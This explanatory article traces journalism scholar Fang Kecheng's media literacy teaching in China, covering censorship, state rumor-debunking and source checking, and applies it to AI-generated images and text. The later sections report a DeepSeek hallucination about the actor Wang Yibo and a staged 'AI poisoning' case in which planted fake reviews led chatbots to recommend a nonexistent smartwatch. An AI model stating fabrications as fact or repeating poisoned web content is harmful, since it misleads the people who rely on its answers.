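# Fang Kecheng's media literacy teaching and its application to AI-generated content

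## Fang Kecheng's path from reporter to public teacher

Fang Kecheng (方可成) is a journalism scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and a former political reporter for *Southern Weekly* (南方周末), a Guangzhou newspaper known for its investigations. He founded and edits News Lab (新闻实验室), a Chinese-language outlet about news, the media and media literacy (媒介素养), which is the ability to find, understand, judge and make media messages. Chinese readers have long needed this ability to cope with censorship and rumor. They now also need it for AI-generated content, meaning text, images, audio or video that a generative model has wholly or mostly produced.

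### Teaching readers and training reporters

Teachers were working on media literacy well before the 2016 alarm over fake news, which led some people to doubt the old lessons. Nieman Lab's *News and media literacy the way it's always been taught* (2017) suggested that the traditional approach might be the wrong response to fake news.

Part of the difficulty is that audiences now publish too. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *現代人必有的媒體素養五大能力*, the journalism professor Liu Huiwen (劉慧雯), who helped to compile Taiwan's white paper on media literacy, lists five abilities: access, analysis, creation, reflection and action. The European Commission had published the same five in 2018. Liu compares the older teaching to opening a black box, because few people worked in the media and the aim was to understand what they were doing. Now that everyone has a phone, Liu argues, each person is a small *zimeiti*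 (自媒体, "self-media") and has to understand what they are doing when they post. On mainland Chinese platforms, the word covers accounts that individuals or small companies run outside the established press.

Training journalists is different from teaching the public. A trainee learns to get to the scene, find witnesses and write the story for an editor who will check it. In Made in China Journal's *Episode 2*, a 2025 podcast, Fang urges young people to take a job at an established outlet if they can get one, even if some of their stories never run, because the work teaches them to do journalism properly. Ordinary readers don't get this training. They see a finished claim on their phones, have no press access, and may have only a minute to decide whether to believe it or share it, so methods for the public have to be quick enough to use in that time. A public teacher also has no enrolled class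 and has to compete for attention with everything else on the screen.

The two jobs overlap more than they used to. Fang says in the same conversation that most CUHK journalism graduates will not become journalists, because there are too few jobs and the pay is poor. Many of his students also think censorship happens only on the internet, so he has to remind them that the media include more than Xiaohongshu and Weibo, two large social platforms.

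Beijing promotes its own digital literacy campaign. Fang Zheng and Zhang Zhi'an of Fudan University (2025) trace it to October 2021, when Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the whole of society should improve its digital literacy to strengthen the social base of the digital economy. A national plan then listed the campaign first among ten priority actions. Official approval probably makes "literacy" a safer word for an independent teacher to use. But a campaign with an economic purpose has little reason to explain how a propaganda order reaches a newsroom, a process Fang Kecheng knows from experience.

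### From *Southern Weekly* to CNPolitics

Fang grew up in Anhui province and spent much of high school drilling for mathematics contests. Winning a prize let him skip the national entrance exam, enter Peking University and choose his subject. In the Made in China Journal podcast, he says he chose journalism partly because he was exhausted by problem sets. The larger reason was the news of 2003. That year, *Southern Metropolis Daily* investigated the death in custody of Sun Zhigang, a young graduate, and its reporting helped end the detention system under which the authorities had held him. Chinese reporters also pressed the government to release more information about SARS after an initial cover-up.

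He earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in six years, and in 2010 he joined *Southern Weekly*, where he had always wanted to work. He stayed until 2013. He now thinks those were the last few years of a golden age. Censorship was tightening, revenue was falling, and people online had begun to call the paper's journalists traitors and slaves of the West.

*Southern Weekly* earned its money from advertising and sales, but it was a subsidiary of *Southern Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper in Guangdong, and its staff were technically state employees. According to Fang, censorship came as orders that the central propaganda department in Beijing sent to the provincial department, which passed them to the paper. An order might forbid a subject, confine the paper to the version put out by Xinhua, the state news agency, or allow a report on condition that the paper didn't play it up. After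 an explosion, reporters rushed to the site, hoping to publish in the few hours before an order came down. Editors learned to put the dullest possible headline on a strong story, a trick Fang calls "counter clickbait". Nobody at the paper thought of covering Tibet, Xinjiang or the 1989 protests.

CNPolitics came out of that newsroom. As Fang tells it in Made in China Journal's *CNPolitics* (2019), the political editor proposed a column in early autumn 2011 that would introduce scholarly research on Chinese politics to general readers. When the editor left for a magazine, Fang took over the column and recruited contributors, mostly students at universities abroad, through a post on Renren, a Chinese social network. The column never ran because the censors disliked showing "Western academic research" to a Chinese audience and wanted only scholars whom the party-state officially recognised.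 Fang and the volunteers built their own website instead and opened accounts on Weibo, WeChat, Zhihu and Facebook. He said he persisted because taxpayers often fund research they cannot access, and he wanted to tear down the wall he saw between the academy and the public.

The project tried infographics, which were hugely popular between 2012 and 2014, and later podcasts, short videos and webinars. Fang avoided some topics and swapped risky words for safer ones when editing, but on Christmas Day 2015 the project's social media accounts disappeared permanently and its website became unreachable from China. Fang attributes the deletion to a single line in a piece about Syria, which mentioned that Bashar al-Assad enjoyed being addressed as father, or "Dada". Chinese media at the time often called Xi Jinping "Xi Dada", which presumably explains the offence. The deleted accounts had about 180,000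 subscribers on WeChat and 80,000 followers on Weibo. The project soon opened new accounts, but by early 2019 they had not regained those numbers.

Funding was also difficult. Fang and his colleagues considered turning CNPolitics into a business but dropped the idea, partly because the topic was too sensitive and partly because they feared commercial interests would harm the content. They couldn't register it as a non-profit under China's new rules for NGOs, so it remained a volunteer group. In 2019, the most Fang hoped for was that it would continue to exist.

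### The university post

By then Fang was finishing a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, which he received in 2019, according to CUHK's *Professor Kecheng Fang Won Early Career Award* (2024). An archived CUHK staff page shows that by March 2021 he was an assistant professor and listed media literacy among his teaching interests. A later version of the page still lists it, along with a 2022 faculty teaching award and publications including a chapter on official rumor-debunking (辟谣) as propaganda. In June 2026 Made in China Journal gave his title as assistant professor and director of the MA in Journalism programme. The International Panel on the Information Environment lists him on its membership committee.

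According to the 2024 award notice, he plans to study how technologies such as AI are reshaping the media. The notice does not cover what he advises ordinary readers to do.

He has also used the post to publicize other people's experiments. Fang's *Using Podcasts to Speak a New Language* presents an interview with Zhang Zhiqi, a former journalist and co-founder of the podcast Stochastic Volatility (随机波动). The podcast lost its account in February 2020 after an episode about plague and language. Its founders started again, and by December 2022 they had around 440,000 subscribers. For the same series, Fang interviewed the founders of Plan C, a critical-thinking education project. One of them, Lan Fang, had moved from reporting to education, as Fang Kecheng had. She had covered public policy at the business magazine *Caixin* and wanted to do civic education, which she approached through critical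 thinking.

### News Lab

Fang had started News Lab by March 2019, before he had his doctorate. A biographical note on ChinaFile, last updated on the 26th of that month, describes it as a WeChat public account focusing on media literacy. A public account is a channel inside WeChat, China's main messaging app, that sends articles to its subscribers. Fang gives neither the exact launch date nor his motive in the CNPolitics interview or the podcast. His motive may have been similar to the one he gave for CNPolitics, with knowledge of how the media work in place of political science, but this is a guess based on what he said about CNPolitics.

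News Lab later became a newsletter too. Its entry in the Reletter directory, *新闻实验室Newsletter*, lists Fang and Ting Zhang as its writers and gives its frequency as twice a week. The listed issues date from around late summer 2024. One follows Kamala Harris's rise in the month after Joe Biden left the presidential race. Another covers the exposure of sex crimes in South Korea in which the perpetrators used deepfake face-swapping to make pornography, so News Lab was reporting on AI-made images by then, at least as news.

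The entry classes the newsletter as "freemium", which means that readers get something free and can pay for more. This is unusual for Chinese media work. A commentator interviewed by China Books Review (2026) recalled that a first WeChat account brought in 100 or 200 yuan a day in readers' tips, while a single article for an outlet could earn 800 to 1,000 yuan. In *Quality Journalism in China Is Not Dead*, Fang (2024) writes that platform restrictions largely prevent news organisations in China from using subscription models. A paid newsletter gets around the restrictions, but he also observes that work published outside the platforms seldom attracts many readers in the mainland, because people are reluctant to use other channels.

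News Lab's readership is unknown. Reletter shows subscriber counts only to paying customers, and the large CNPolitics figures are for a different project on a different subject. The format suggests that News Lab's readers already look for good information, so they may well be the people who need the lessons least. Fang has not described any deletion of News Lab comparable to the one in 2015. The shift from "WeChat public account" in 2019 to "newsletter" in the podcast's 2025 guest notes could reflect pressure, money or simple preference.

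### What a reader in mainland China faces

The professional press that might have done the checking for readers has shrunk. Fang cites a count of investigative stories in *Southern Metropolis Daily*, the paper that broke the Sun Zhigang case, which fell from 169 in 2011 to six in 2019. Its in-depth reporting page disappeared the following year. Fang thinks the collapse of the business model mattered more than Xi Jinping's tighter political control, which most outsiders blame, but he says in the Made in China Journal podcast that the two are connected. Commercial papers handed a large share of their profits to the party papers that owned them, and this gave them bargaining power, sometimes enough to push back against a propaganda order on an important story. They lost that power when advertising moved to social media. The decline has continued, and a teaser on Reletter's *Lingua Sinica* page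 in spring 2026 mentions a new wave of newspapers announcing that they would close.

Readers have moved to platforms, where authors can lose their accounts overnight. In June 2023 Weibo banned Wu Xiaobo, a business writer with more than 4.7 million followers who had compared China's economic troubles to the Great Depression (Hong Kong Free Press, *China censors prominent journalist who raised concerns about economy*, 2023). According to China Media Project, the internet regulator closed around 20,000 leading influencer accounts in one sweep and reminded the rest to follow "correct guidance", a phrase for the party's control of opinion. Readers who want to check what a deleted account wrote last year may find nothing there. Fang sees the public dividing as a result. Some people seek out independent sources using VPNs, software that gets around the national blocking system, while the majority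 read what the platform's algorithm and the censors leave in the feed.

In many countries, a teacher could tell people to trust established outlets, because the outlets are independent of one another and a rival gains by exposing a mistake. In mainland China, every institutional news outlet belongs to the state. If ten of them carry the same account, it may come from ten separate inquiries or from one instruction to use Xinhua's copy, and readers can't tell which from the articles. A lack of coverage is just as hard to interpret. After a driver killed 35 people in Zhuhai in November 2024, censorship kept the established outlets' coverage thin, and much of the first-hand reporting came from WeChat accounts, at least one of them run by a professional journalist publishing independently.

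The advice would also have steered readers away from one of the most important investigations of 2018. "The Vaccine King" exposed safety violations at the vaccine maker Changchun Changsheng. It appeared on a WeChat account founded by Zhang Yuqun, a former colleague of Fang's at *Southern Weekly*. Fang interviewed Zhang for China Media Project's *Finding a Niche with Innovative Stories* (2021).

Trusting independent creators instead would be worse. Fang says in the podcast that most creators on Chinese platforms are in it purely for money, and that those who cover current affairs tend towards nationalism because it is safe and profitable. State-owned papers still break stories. In July 2024 *The Beijing News* revealed that tankers were carrying cooking oil straight after industrial oil, without being cleaned in between. A user of the video site Bilibili then made a video using public data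 to trace where one of the trucks had been. Bilibili removed the video, but other platforms carried copies. A reader who wanted the full story needed both the state-owned paper's report and the amateur's video, and had to judge each on its evidence.

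## How Fang teaches source checking and the recognition of manipulation

In April 2017, while still a doctoral student, Fang wrote *How Western Fake News Took Over China's Social Media* (2017) for the news site Sixth Tone. He defined media literacy there as "the skills of accessing, analyzing, and evaluating media content". This definition covers the skills of a reader but not creating and posting, which Liu Huiwen includes. CUHK's staff page gives no titles or syllabi for his courses, so the best guide to what he taught up to 2022 is his publications and interviews. These are stronger on why false stories spread than on what to do about them, and readers have to turn to other teachers for step-by-step drills.

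### Asking who profits

In the 2017 article, Fang mostly describes how *yingxiao hao* (营销号, "marketing accounts") make money. Small start-ups run these accounts on Weibo and WeChat. They have few staff and little time, so they translate eye-catching stories from Western tabloids, clickbait sites and fake news sites, without permission and usually without checking them. The stories attract followers, who attract advertisers and occasionally investors. College Daily, one of these accounts, raised 10 million yuan (about $1.45 million) in February 2016. It later published fake stories about that year's American election, such as a satirical site's claim that Barack Obama would refuse to leave the White House if Donald Trump won.

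Fang later studied how people in the wider *zimeiti* business define the word, whom they include and how they justify what they do. For *What is Zimeiti?* (2021), he read 19 industry reports from 2015 to 2020 and more than 75,000 characters of speeches from four national *zimeiti* conferences. The word comes from the English "we media", a phrase used by American writers who hoped that blogs would give ordinary people a voice. In China, the company that named itself WeMedia was backed by venture capital. Fang found that the industry mainly used *zimeiti* to mean a business that turns attention into money, though conference speakers liked to say that everybody is *zimeiti*. Any new way of earning money on a platform could count, but the definition left out social and political questions. One of the speakers, Wu Xiaobo, had an account valued at 2 billion yuan in 2017. Weibo banned him in 2023.

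The choice of material favors this result. Companies that sell data and advertising services and the organizers of a trade conference will naturally write about revenue. Someone like Zhang Yuqun, who published the vaccine investigation on WeChat, would hardly appear in their documents.

In an interview with Lee (2022), *The money behind China's non-state, nationalist media diet*, Fang finds *zimeiti* tamer on the whole than the old commercial press. He mentions one exception, an article then going viral on WeChat about a lawyer who had apparently sued a local government over unreasonable quarantine rules. He explains why *zimeiti* is tamer with what he calls a push-and-pull model. Political and commercial forces push all Chinese media towards safe or nationalistic content. At *Southern Weekly* and *Caixin*, a group of professional journalists pulled the other way, but *zimeiti* has no comparable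 group. Fang guesses that *zimeiti* supplies more than half of what Chinese people read and watch, perhaps more than 80%, though he says nobody has the data to check this.

Knowing how an account earns its money helps readers predict its mistakes. An account that earns its money from clicks and employs no reporters will tend to exaggerate, and in China it will do so in ways that censors tolerate. These incentives don't make any particular story false, and *Southern Weekly* also relied on advertising and sales.

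### Noticing emotional pressure

Headlines often reveal the business model. Hu Lin, a librarian at Sichuan University, began a September 2021 lecture on spotting false news with a long list of stock phrases from articles that people share on WeChat. They include "stunned after reading", "whatever you do, don't eat it", "early sign of cancer", "America is panicking" and "the West is terrified". Many play on health fears or national pride, and the appeals to national pride are what one would expect from Fang's account of the market.

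State outlets have learned to use emotion as well. Fang spent several years studying why the Communist Party's own media, which had been losing influence since the press went commercial, became popular again on social media. *People's Daily* and CCTV News did best. He first presented the work at the University of Pennsylvania under the title *Chicken Soup for the Soul, Prepared by the Communist Party*. "Chicken soup" is a common Chinese term for sentimental, uplifting writing. Fang explained in a later talk in Hong Kong that he measured how articles performed, looked for what the viral ones had in common, and then interviewed the outlets' social media editors about their methods. He calls the change "tabloidization" in the title of the resulting 2022 book chapter. Readers therefore can't assume that official news will sound dry, or that a tearful story about a soldier or a nurse comes from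 someone chasing clicks.

Emotional content sometimes makes no political claim. With Y. Peng and T. Yang, Fang studied *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper that practitioners of the Falun Gong spiritual movement founded in the United States. Their paper, which CUHK lists as *The dark side of entertainment?* (2023), is about how viral entertainment built an "attention base" for the outlet's far-right politics. Checking each post for errors would help little here, since a funny video may contain nothing to refute. It is more useful to ask who runs the page and what else they publish.

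Other teachers have turned this into a routine. In *Web Literacy for Student Fact-Checkers*, Caulfield (2017) treats checking one's own emotions as the habit on which the others depend, with a strong reaction as the signal to start checking. A handout from the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, asks readers to notice the emotion, pause, and decide whether the source is a recognized news outlet, an unfamiliar organization or an ordinary user. If it is an ordinary user, they then look at the comments and the evidence and search for the claim elsewhere. These steps are meant to take a minute or two.

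### From first sight to verdict

In March 2017 an article called "Flock of Drug-Addicted Parrots Fight With Poppy Farmers" got more than 100,000 upvotes on WeChat. Fang uses it as an example in the Sixth Tone article, where he gives its origin and his verdict but not the steps in between. The steps below therefore draw on Caulfield and other teachers.

The headline is funny rather than frightening, which makes it easy to pass on without thinking. The first step is to find its source, which Caulfield calls going upstream. The WeChat article was a translation from the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid that had taken the story from a rival, the *Daily Mirror*. All three versions came from one report, though a reader who found them all might feel reassured. Sources are independent when each has its own way of knowing what happened, such as a reporter who went to the fields. By the same test, ten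 Chinese newspapers that print one Xinhua dispatch count as one source.

The next method is lateral reading, which means judging a page by leaving it to see what others say about its author and its claim. Signs of quality on the page itself, such as a professional design, are easy to fake. Fang opens his article with the 2017 vote by Wikipedia's editors to ban the *Daily Mail* as a reference, calling it "generally unreliable". A search for the paper soon after the vote would have turned this up. Sam Wineburg, the Stanford education researcher most closely associated with lateral reading, told Stanford Magazine, in *You're the Fact Checker Now* (2017), that such checking is among "the basic duties of informed citizenship". Lateral reading isn't enough by itself, though, because unreliable papers also print true stories.

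The reader then has to separate the headline's claims. Huang Kangni (黃康妮), who teaches a fact-checking course at Fu Jen Catholic University in Taiwan, gives students three steps, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center: establish the source and its authority, separate checkable facts from opinions and value judgments, and look for the motive behind the message. The parrot story contains at least two factual claims. Farmers and local officials in India could confirm that parrots raid poppy fields, but confirming that the birds are addicted would take someone who had studied them. Whether the farmers deserve compensation would be a matter of opinion.

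Fang then judges each claim separately. He concludes that the farmers do have a problem, because parrots routinely plunder their crops, but that the story wildly overstated the addiction. It would also have been wrong to dismiss the whole story as fake.

The article's second example is outright distortion. After the 2016 election, the publisher of *The New York Times* wrote to readers that the paper had covered it "with agility and creativity". Marketing accounts turned this into a letter of apology in which he supposedly admitted that the paper had been a cheerleader for Hillary Clinton. In the lecture, Hu Lin calls this trick "twisting the original meaning" and warns against trusting news from "second-hand dealers". Anyone who opened the letter could have spotted the distortion in minutes, but Fang points out that Chinese readers are less likely to check because of the language barrier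 and the difficulty of reaching foreign news sites. These obstacles make the method hardest to use in the place he is writing about. Readers who can't get to an original can still see whether the article links to it or quotes it at any length, and can decide not to share the story.

Pictures need checking too. The China Project's *How 'self-media' in China has become a hub for misinformation* describes a *zimeiti* account that claimed, two days after the Las Vegas shooting of October 2017, that people in Texas were bringing guns onto the street. The photographs showed mothers carrying assault rifles in supermarkets. Texas allows people to carry rifles openly, so such pictures could be genuine and have nothing to do with Las Vegas. Readers need to check when they were taken. Caulfield teaches them to do this with reverse image search, in which they give the picture to a search engine and look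 for older copies.

### When the correction itself needs checking

Caulfield recommends first looking for a correction that somebody has already published, which is usually quicker. This approach is difficult in China for a reason Fang explored in a chapter of Wasserman and Madrid-Morales's *Disinformation in the Global South* (2022).

The chapter begins with Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan. On December 30, 2019, he warned former classmates in a WeChat group about seven cases of SARS from a local market. On New Year's Day, the police announced that they had summoned and punished eight people for "spreading false information" about pneumonia. Xinhua repeated this and added that investigators had found no significant human-to-human transmission. Li was among those punished. He died of COVID-19 on February 7. The disease was a close relative of SARS, so a pedantic checker could have marked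 his message false even though the warning was right.

Fang studied how the party-state had taken over fact-checking during the COVID-19 outbreak by comparing two sites' sections on the disease. The Joint Rumor-Debunking Platform ("The Joint") belongs to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and is managed by Xinhua's website. Jiao Zhen belongs to the technology company Tencent. Fang and an assistant collected the articles that each site published, for alternate days from January 18 to June 30, 2020. They had 751 articles after accounting for 62 that appeared on both sites, and recorded each one's sources, rating and subject.

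| | The Joint (state) | Jiao Zhen (Tencent) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in the sample | 484 | 329 |
| Government bodies, as a share of cited sources | 63.0% | 20.4% |
| Experts, as a share of cited sources | 11.2% | 46.2% |
| Articles citing only one source | 90.3% | 87.8% |

Both sites looked much like PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, with green labels for true claims and red for false ones. Neither explained its methods. Articles that cited a government body cited no other source. Both sites mostly checked ordinary people's posts, and rated as false every claim that questioned the government's pandemic response.

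Some of the ratings had little to do with facts. On June 9, The Joint applied the label "false rumor" to the claim that the pandemic had worsened China's foreign relations. Its only evidence was a government white paper and a vice-minister's remark that China's "circle of friends has grown". Had The Joint followed Huang's second step, it would not have checked this claim, because the state of a country's foreign relations is largely a matter of judgment.

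Fang is less persuasive about a rating on Jiao Zhen. A pharmacist writing for the site found no solid research behind the claim that an antibacterial lotion for women could prevent diseases such as SARS, and the site rated the claim "no conclusion". Fang suspects the site was afraid to offend supporters of traditional Chinese medicine, who include Xi Jinping. He may be right, especially as the site gave most such claims the same rating, but a careful checker could choose "no conclusion" simply because nobody has run a proper trial.

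A larger gap in the study is that Fang recorded how the sites supported their verdicts but did not count how many were wrong. A fact-check that cites one source can still be correct. In April 2020, The Joint was publishing more than five articles a day, most of them local governments' denials of outbreaks in their own areas. China was then confirming fewer than 100 new cases on most days, so many of those denials were probably true. Local officials had case numbers that an outsider would have struggled to get. But they also had a reason to hide an outbreak, and readers could not tell from the articles whether a denial was honest.

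Jiao Zhen's early work is a better argument for corrections. In the first month it reacted faster than The Joint, and 74.3% of its articles dealt with the virus and how to avoid it. Many cited experts. From March onwards, 71.2% of its articles covered the government's handling of the pandemic, all favorably. Fang attributes the change to political pressure. The site was therefore a fairly good source on hygiene in February but a poor one on policy in April.

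Corrections can also change what readers believe. Yan Wenjie, Liu Yusi and Zhou Ruiming (2023) ran an online experiment with 508 Chinese social media users. Fact-checks made participants less likely to believe false news and more likely to recognize true news as accurate. Checks that confirmed a true story were particularly effective when they came from news organizations and professionals. A reader who ignored every correction would lose this benefit, but if people believe fact-checks, a wrong one can do serious harm.

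So a "debunked" label is itself a claim to check. The reader can open the article and see who supplied the evidence, and whether that person or office would suffer if the rumor were true. A doctor who explains why a home remedy doesn't work deserves more trust than a city government that denies its own mistake. The absence of a label is also weak evidence that a story is true. Fang noted in 2017 that under Chinese law people could face up to three years in prison for false rumors reposted at least 500 times, yet imported fake stories about Western politics mostly stayed online.

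Second opinions are hard to find. In 2018 an unofficial WeChat project called the Center Against Overseas False Rumors had about 22 volunteer writers and published three or four checks a week, according to a Poynter report excerpted by Nieman Lab. The Joint published more than that in a day. In *The Chinese fact checkers taking on the Covid infodemic* (2022), Fang said that independent checkers alone would take a long time to get results, and he called it "disappointing" that Chinese platforms had done so little to promote them. Until that changes, readers will often find only the official answer, and when it concerns the government's own conduct, they may have to leave the question open.

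## How the teaching extends to AI-generated text and images

Fang addressed his few known statements about AI to scholars and journalists. None is advice for ordinary readers or schoolteachers, though back issues of News Lab may contain such advice.

Fang's fullest piece on the subject is a 2023 essay, *Who is ChatGPT*. In July 2023, twelve Chinese communication scholars questioned ChatGPT for a dialogue in the journal *Communication and Society* (李, 邱 and colleagues, *華人傳播學者對話ChatGPT*, 2023), and the journal invited Fang to analyze the answers. Fang (2023) asks whether a large language model can serve social scientists as a diligent student, a reliable research assistant or an independent principal investigator, the person who leads a project. He examines the model's training data, how users word their prompts, and whether a system based on probabilities can have cognitive abilities. He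 advises colleagues to stay calm, remain in charge of their own scholarship and actively look for ways to use the model's abilities.

In October 2025, CUHK listed Fang, by then an associate professor, as a speaker at *AI浪潮下,新聞行業的機遇與挑戰* (2025), a seminar on the opportunities and challenges that AI brings to the news industry. The topics were how newsrooms use AI and how journalists can keep their values. No transcript seems to be public.

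Applying his teaching to a fake picture or a chatbot's answer therefore means extending it. Fang is not known to have commented on the three Chinese cases below, but they are a fair test of the habits that he, Caulfield and others teach.

### The child in the rubble

After an earthquake struck Tibet in January 2025, social media users shared an AI-generated picture of a child buried under rubble as if it showed a real victim. The child had six fingers on one hand, so a reader who looked closely could have spotted the fake.

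That test is becoming less reliable. Fudan University researchers recall that in 2023 people shared an AI-made video of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, and most still saw deepfakes as an experiment or a joke. Realism has improved rapidly since. Hsu Chih-Chung (許志仲), a Taiwanese computer scientist who has built a deepfake detector, says in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI生成越來越真,還有哪些手法區別真偽?* that generators are developing far faster than detectors. He explains that swapping a face in real footage leaves clues, but a fully artificial picture is harder to judge. Many images also reach fact-checkers only after repeated forwarding has ruined their quality. Hsu still suggests watching the mouth in a video, because a faked mouth often blurs or never quite closes, and this is visible even in a poor copy.

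Forgers can look for flaws too. Someone who generates twenty pictures can throw away the ones that show six-fingered hands and post the best of the rest. A reader who has learned to count fingers may then trust that picture more than a reader who never learned to.

Searching for an image's source is a better check than looking for flaws in it. Taiwan FactCheck Center did both with fake group photographs of DeepSeek's staff, which circulated in early 2025 after the Chinese AI company became famous. In one version, a woman had a single nostril and a man's neck was too long, and a detection tool gave a more than 97% chance that the picture was AI-generated. In another, the company's logo was wrong. The center also searched DeepSeek's website and foreign news reports and found no such team photograph. A better generator would have fixed the nostril and the neck, but it would not have put the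 picture on DeepSeek's website. The search isn't conclusive, since a genuine photograph can leak, but it does put the burden of proof on whoever posted the picture.

The same questions work for the earthquake picture. A real photograph of a trapped child has a photographer and a location, and there are usually rescuers who remember the child. If a post identifies none of these, the reader has no reason to believe it, however good the picture looks. Caulfield's emotional check also helps, because few images create a stronger urge to share immediately.

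Reverse image search is less dependable than it was for the Texas photographs. A copy from before the earthquake proves that the picture does not show it, but if the search finds nothing, the picture may be either a new photograph or a new fake, since neither would have earlier copies. Independent confirmation is also scarce in Tibet, which Fang's old newspaper never thought of covering. Often a careful reader can conclude only that a picture is unconfirmed, which is still enough reason not to share it.

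Reading the comments is an unreliable way to check a post. In its handout, the News Literacy Project tells readers to look at the comments when a post comes from an ordinary user. But tibetol.cn's *Behind Deepfakes* (2026), a Chinese article about misinformation on Tibet, warns that networks of fake accounts coordinate their posts and flood comment sections to create an illusion of agreement. An account's owner can also block a commenter who knows the truth. China Daily (2025) reports that livestream sellers used an AI clone of the actress Wen Zhengrong, made from old footage, for more than half a year. When she commented, "If you're Wen Zhengrong, then who am I?", they blocked her.

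### The apology from DeepSeek

AI-generated text lacks the visual errors, such as the wrong number of fingers, that can give away an AI-generated image. By March 2025, people had begun to treat a chatbot's output as news. The DeepSeek chatbot's answers were trending on Chinese social media under hashtags about the jobs AI couldn't replace or the country's most livable cities, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek’s popularity fuels concerns over misinformation* (2025).

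In July that year, media outlets repeated a fabricated story that DeepSeek had apologized to the actor Wang Yibo for linking him to a criminal case. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* (2025), an entry in the organization's AI incident monitor, attributes the false claims to AI models, including DeepSeek, and faults the media for spreading them without verification. The entry's summary is itself tagged "AI generated", so a careful reader would check the news report behind it before relying on the details.

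A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. These errors are hard to spot because a model builds sentences from likely words, and the sentences read just as smoothly when they are false. For this reason, Fang's 2023 question about probability matters to ordinary readers, though he put it to scholars.

Going upstream to the original source quickly exposes the apology. "DeepSeek" is the name of both a company and its chatbot. The company would normally publish an apology through its own channels, whereas the chatbot will write one for almost anyone who asks, and that text commits nobody to anything. The reader has to find out which DeepSeek the headline refers to and then look for the statement on the company's site or official account.

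Preferring established media doesn't help when the outlets haven't checked the claim, and counting outlets doesn't help if they all copied one report. Asking the chatbot whether the apology is real may be the worst check, because the false claim started there, and a chatbot that searches the web may now find the news reports and cite them as proof.

Style is a weak clue as well. An article carried by East View Press includes advice to Chinese internet users that lists flat emotional tone, logical inconsistencies and vague facts as possible signs of AI writing. But corporate apologies tend to be flat and vague even when people write them. Hsu thinks AI text is already hard to detect automatically and will get harder, partly because people who use AI all the time are starting to sound like it.

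The same article then tells users to verify sources and rely on "authoritative media outlets or official channels". An official channel is the right place to check the Wang Yibo story, because only the company can say whether it apologized. But relying on official channels to check a claim about an official's own conduct raises the same problem that Fang found in state rumor-debunking.

### The watch that did not exist

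Lateral reading depends on the rest of the web being mostly independent of the page being checked. In March 2026 China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, showed how easily someone can fake that independence. For its annual consumer rights gala, an industry insider invented a smartwatch called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing", "black hole-level battery life" and a blood sugar test. According to China Media Project, the insider used software bought openly online to produce false specifications and AI-written reviews from invented customers and experts, and spread them around the web. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several chatbots were.

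The industry calls this generative engine optimization (GEO), which means using techniques to influence what AI models find and recommend. State media call the abusive kind "AI poisoning". It works because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can't reliably tell a real customer from someone pretending to be one. Sixth Tone found GEO services on sale on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan for three months. One provider told CCTV it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three of any AI platform's recommendations. That guarantee is a sales pitch, and CCTV staged the demonstration to make a point, but readers in China could look up the shop listings themselves.

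The number of reviews means little if they may all come from one source. Suppose a careless reviewer has a one in ten chance of praising a watch that doesn't exist. If three such reviewers work separately, the chance that all three praise it is one in a thousand, so their agreement is good evidence that the watch is real. If one careless person writes all three reviews, the chance is still one in ten. If that person is paid to praise the watch, the reviews are worthless as evidence, however many there are. Agreement between chatbots also adds little, because they may all have drawn on the same planted pages.

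In a case like this, the reader needs to leave the page and also find someone with independent knowledge of the device. Measuring blood sugar is a medical function, so a regulator or a hospital might have a record of it. A shop might stock the device, or a known reviewer might have worn it. To check a chatbot's recommendation, the reader needs to ask for its sources, open them and see who runs them. The *21st Century Economic Herald*, a Chinese business paper, reported that the most vulnerable models rely heavily on Douyin, Bilibili and Baidu's Baijiahao, where almost anyone can publish.

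Fang's question about who profits may be the quickest test here. A company that sells watches gains from the recommendation, and it can pay for the pages the recommendation draws on. The question is harder to apply to a chatbot's answer, which has no visible advertiser, than to a marketing account, whose readers can look at what else it sells.

The absurd specifications, including the black holes, should also have made people suspicious, but that clue was specific to the stunt. A real seller would invent a watch that was slightly better than its rivals.

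Political bias, like money, can distort a chatbot's answers. Chinese officials have added "AI poisoning" to their older warnings about hostile foreign forces, and in December 2025 the Ministry of State Security warned of models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives". David Bandurski, China Media Project's director, replies that Chinese models have built-in political bias. If he is right, a Chinese chatbot could be useless for checking a claim about the government even if it is adequate for comparing watches, much as Jiao Zhen was better on hygiene than on policy.

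### What a label can settle

China has tried to make some of this checking unnecessary. Rules in force since January 2023 required businesses that offered deepfake services to label the results and obtain their users' real identities, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *AI deepfake news anchors found in pro-China footage on social media* (2023). A month after the rules took effect, the research firm Graphika reported finding invented news anchors in pro-China videos, which meant that viewers could no longer treat a presenter behind a desk as evidence of a newsroom. One of the anchors, "Alex", criticized American inaction on gun violence.

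The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, go further. Companies that generate content for the public must add a label that people can see or hear, such as words on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the technical information that travels with it. Platforms have to check for that hidden label when a user uploads something:

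| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the file | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

The rules forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or forge the labels. But a user can ask for content without the visible label, and the company may supply it if the user accepts responsibility for labeling and the company keeps a record for at least six months.

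A missing label doesn't prove that content was made without AI. A screenshot of a picture doesn't carry the original file's metadata. Someone who runs a model on a private computer can skip the labels, and a forger has good reason to. Almost a year after the labeling rules took effect, police were still announcing cases like those in Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). One man made a fake car crash video with AI and posted it on Douyin. Another faked a crash involving a particular brand of car, along with footage of a company head, to attract followers.

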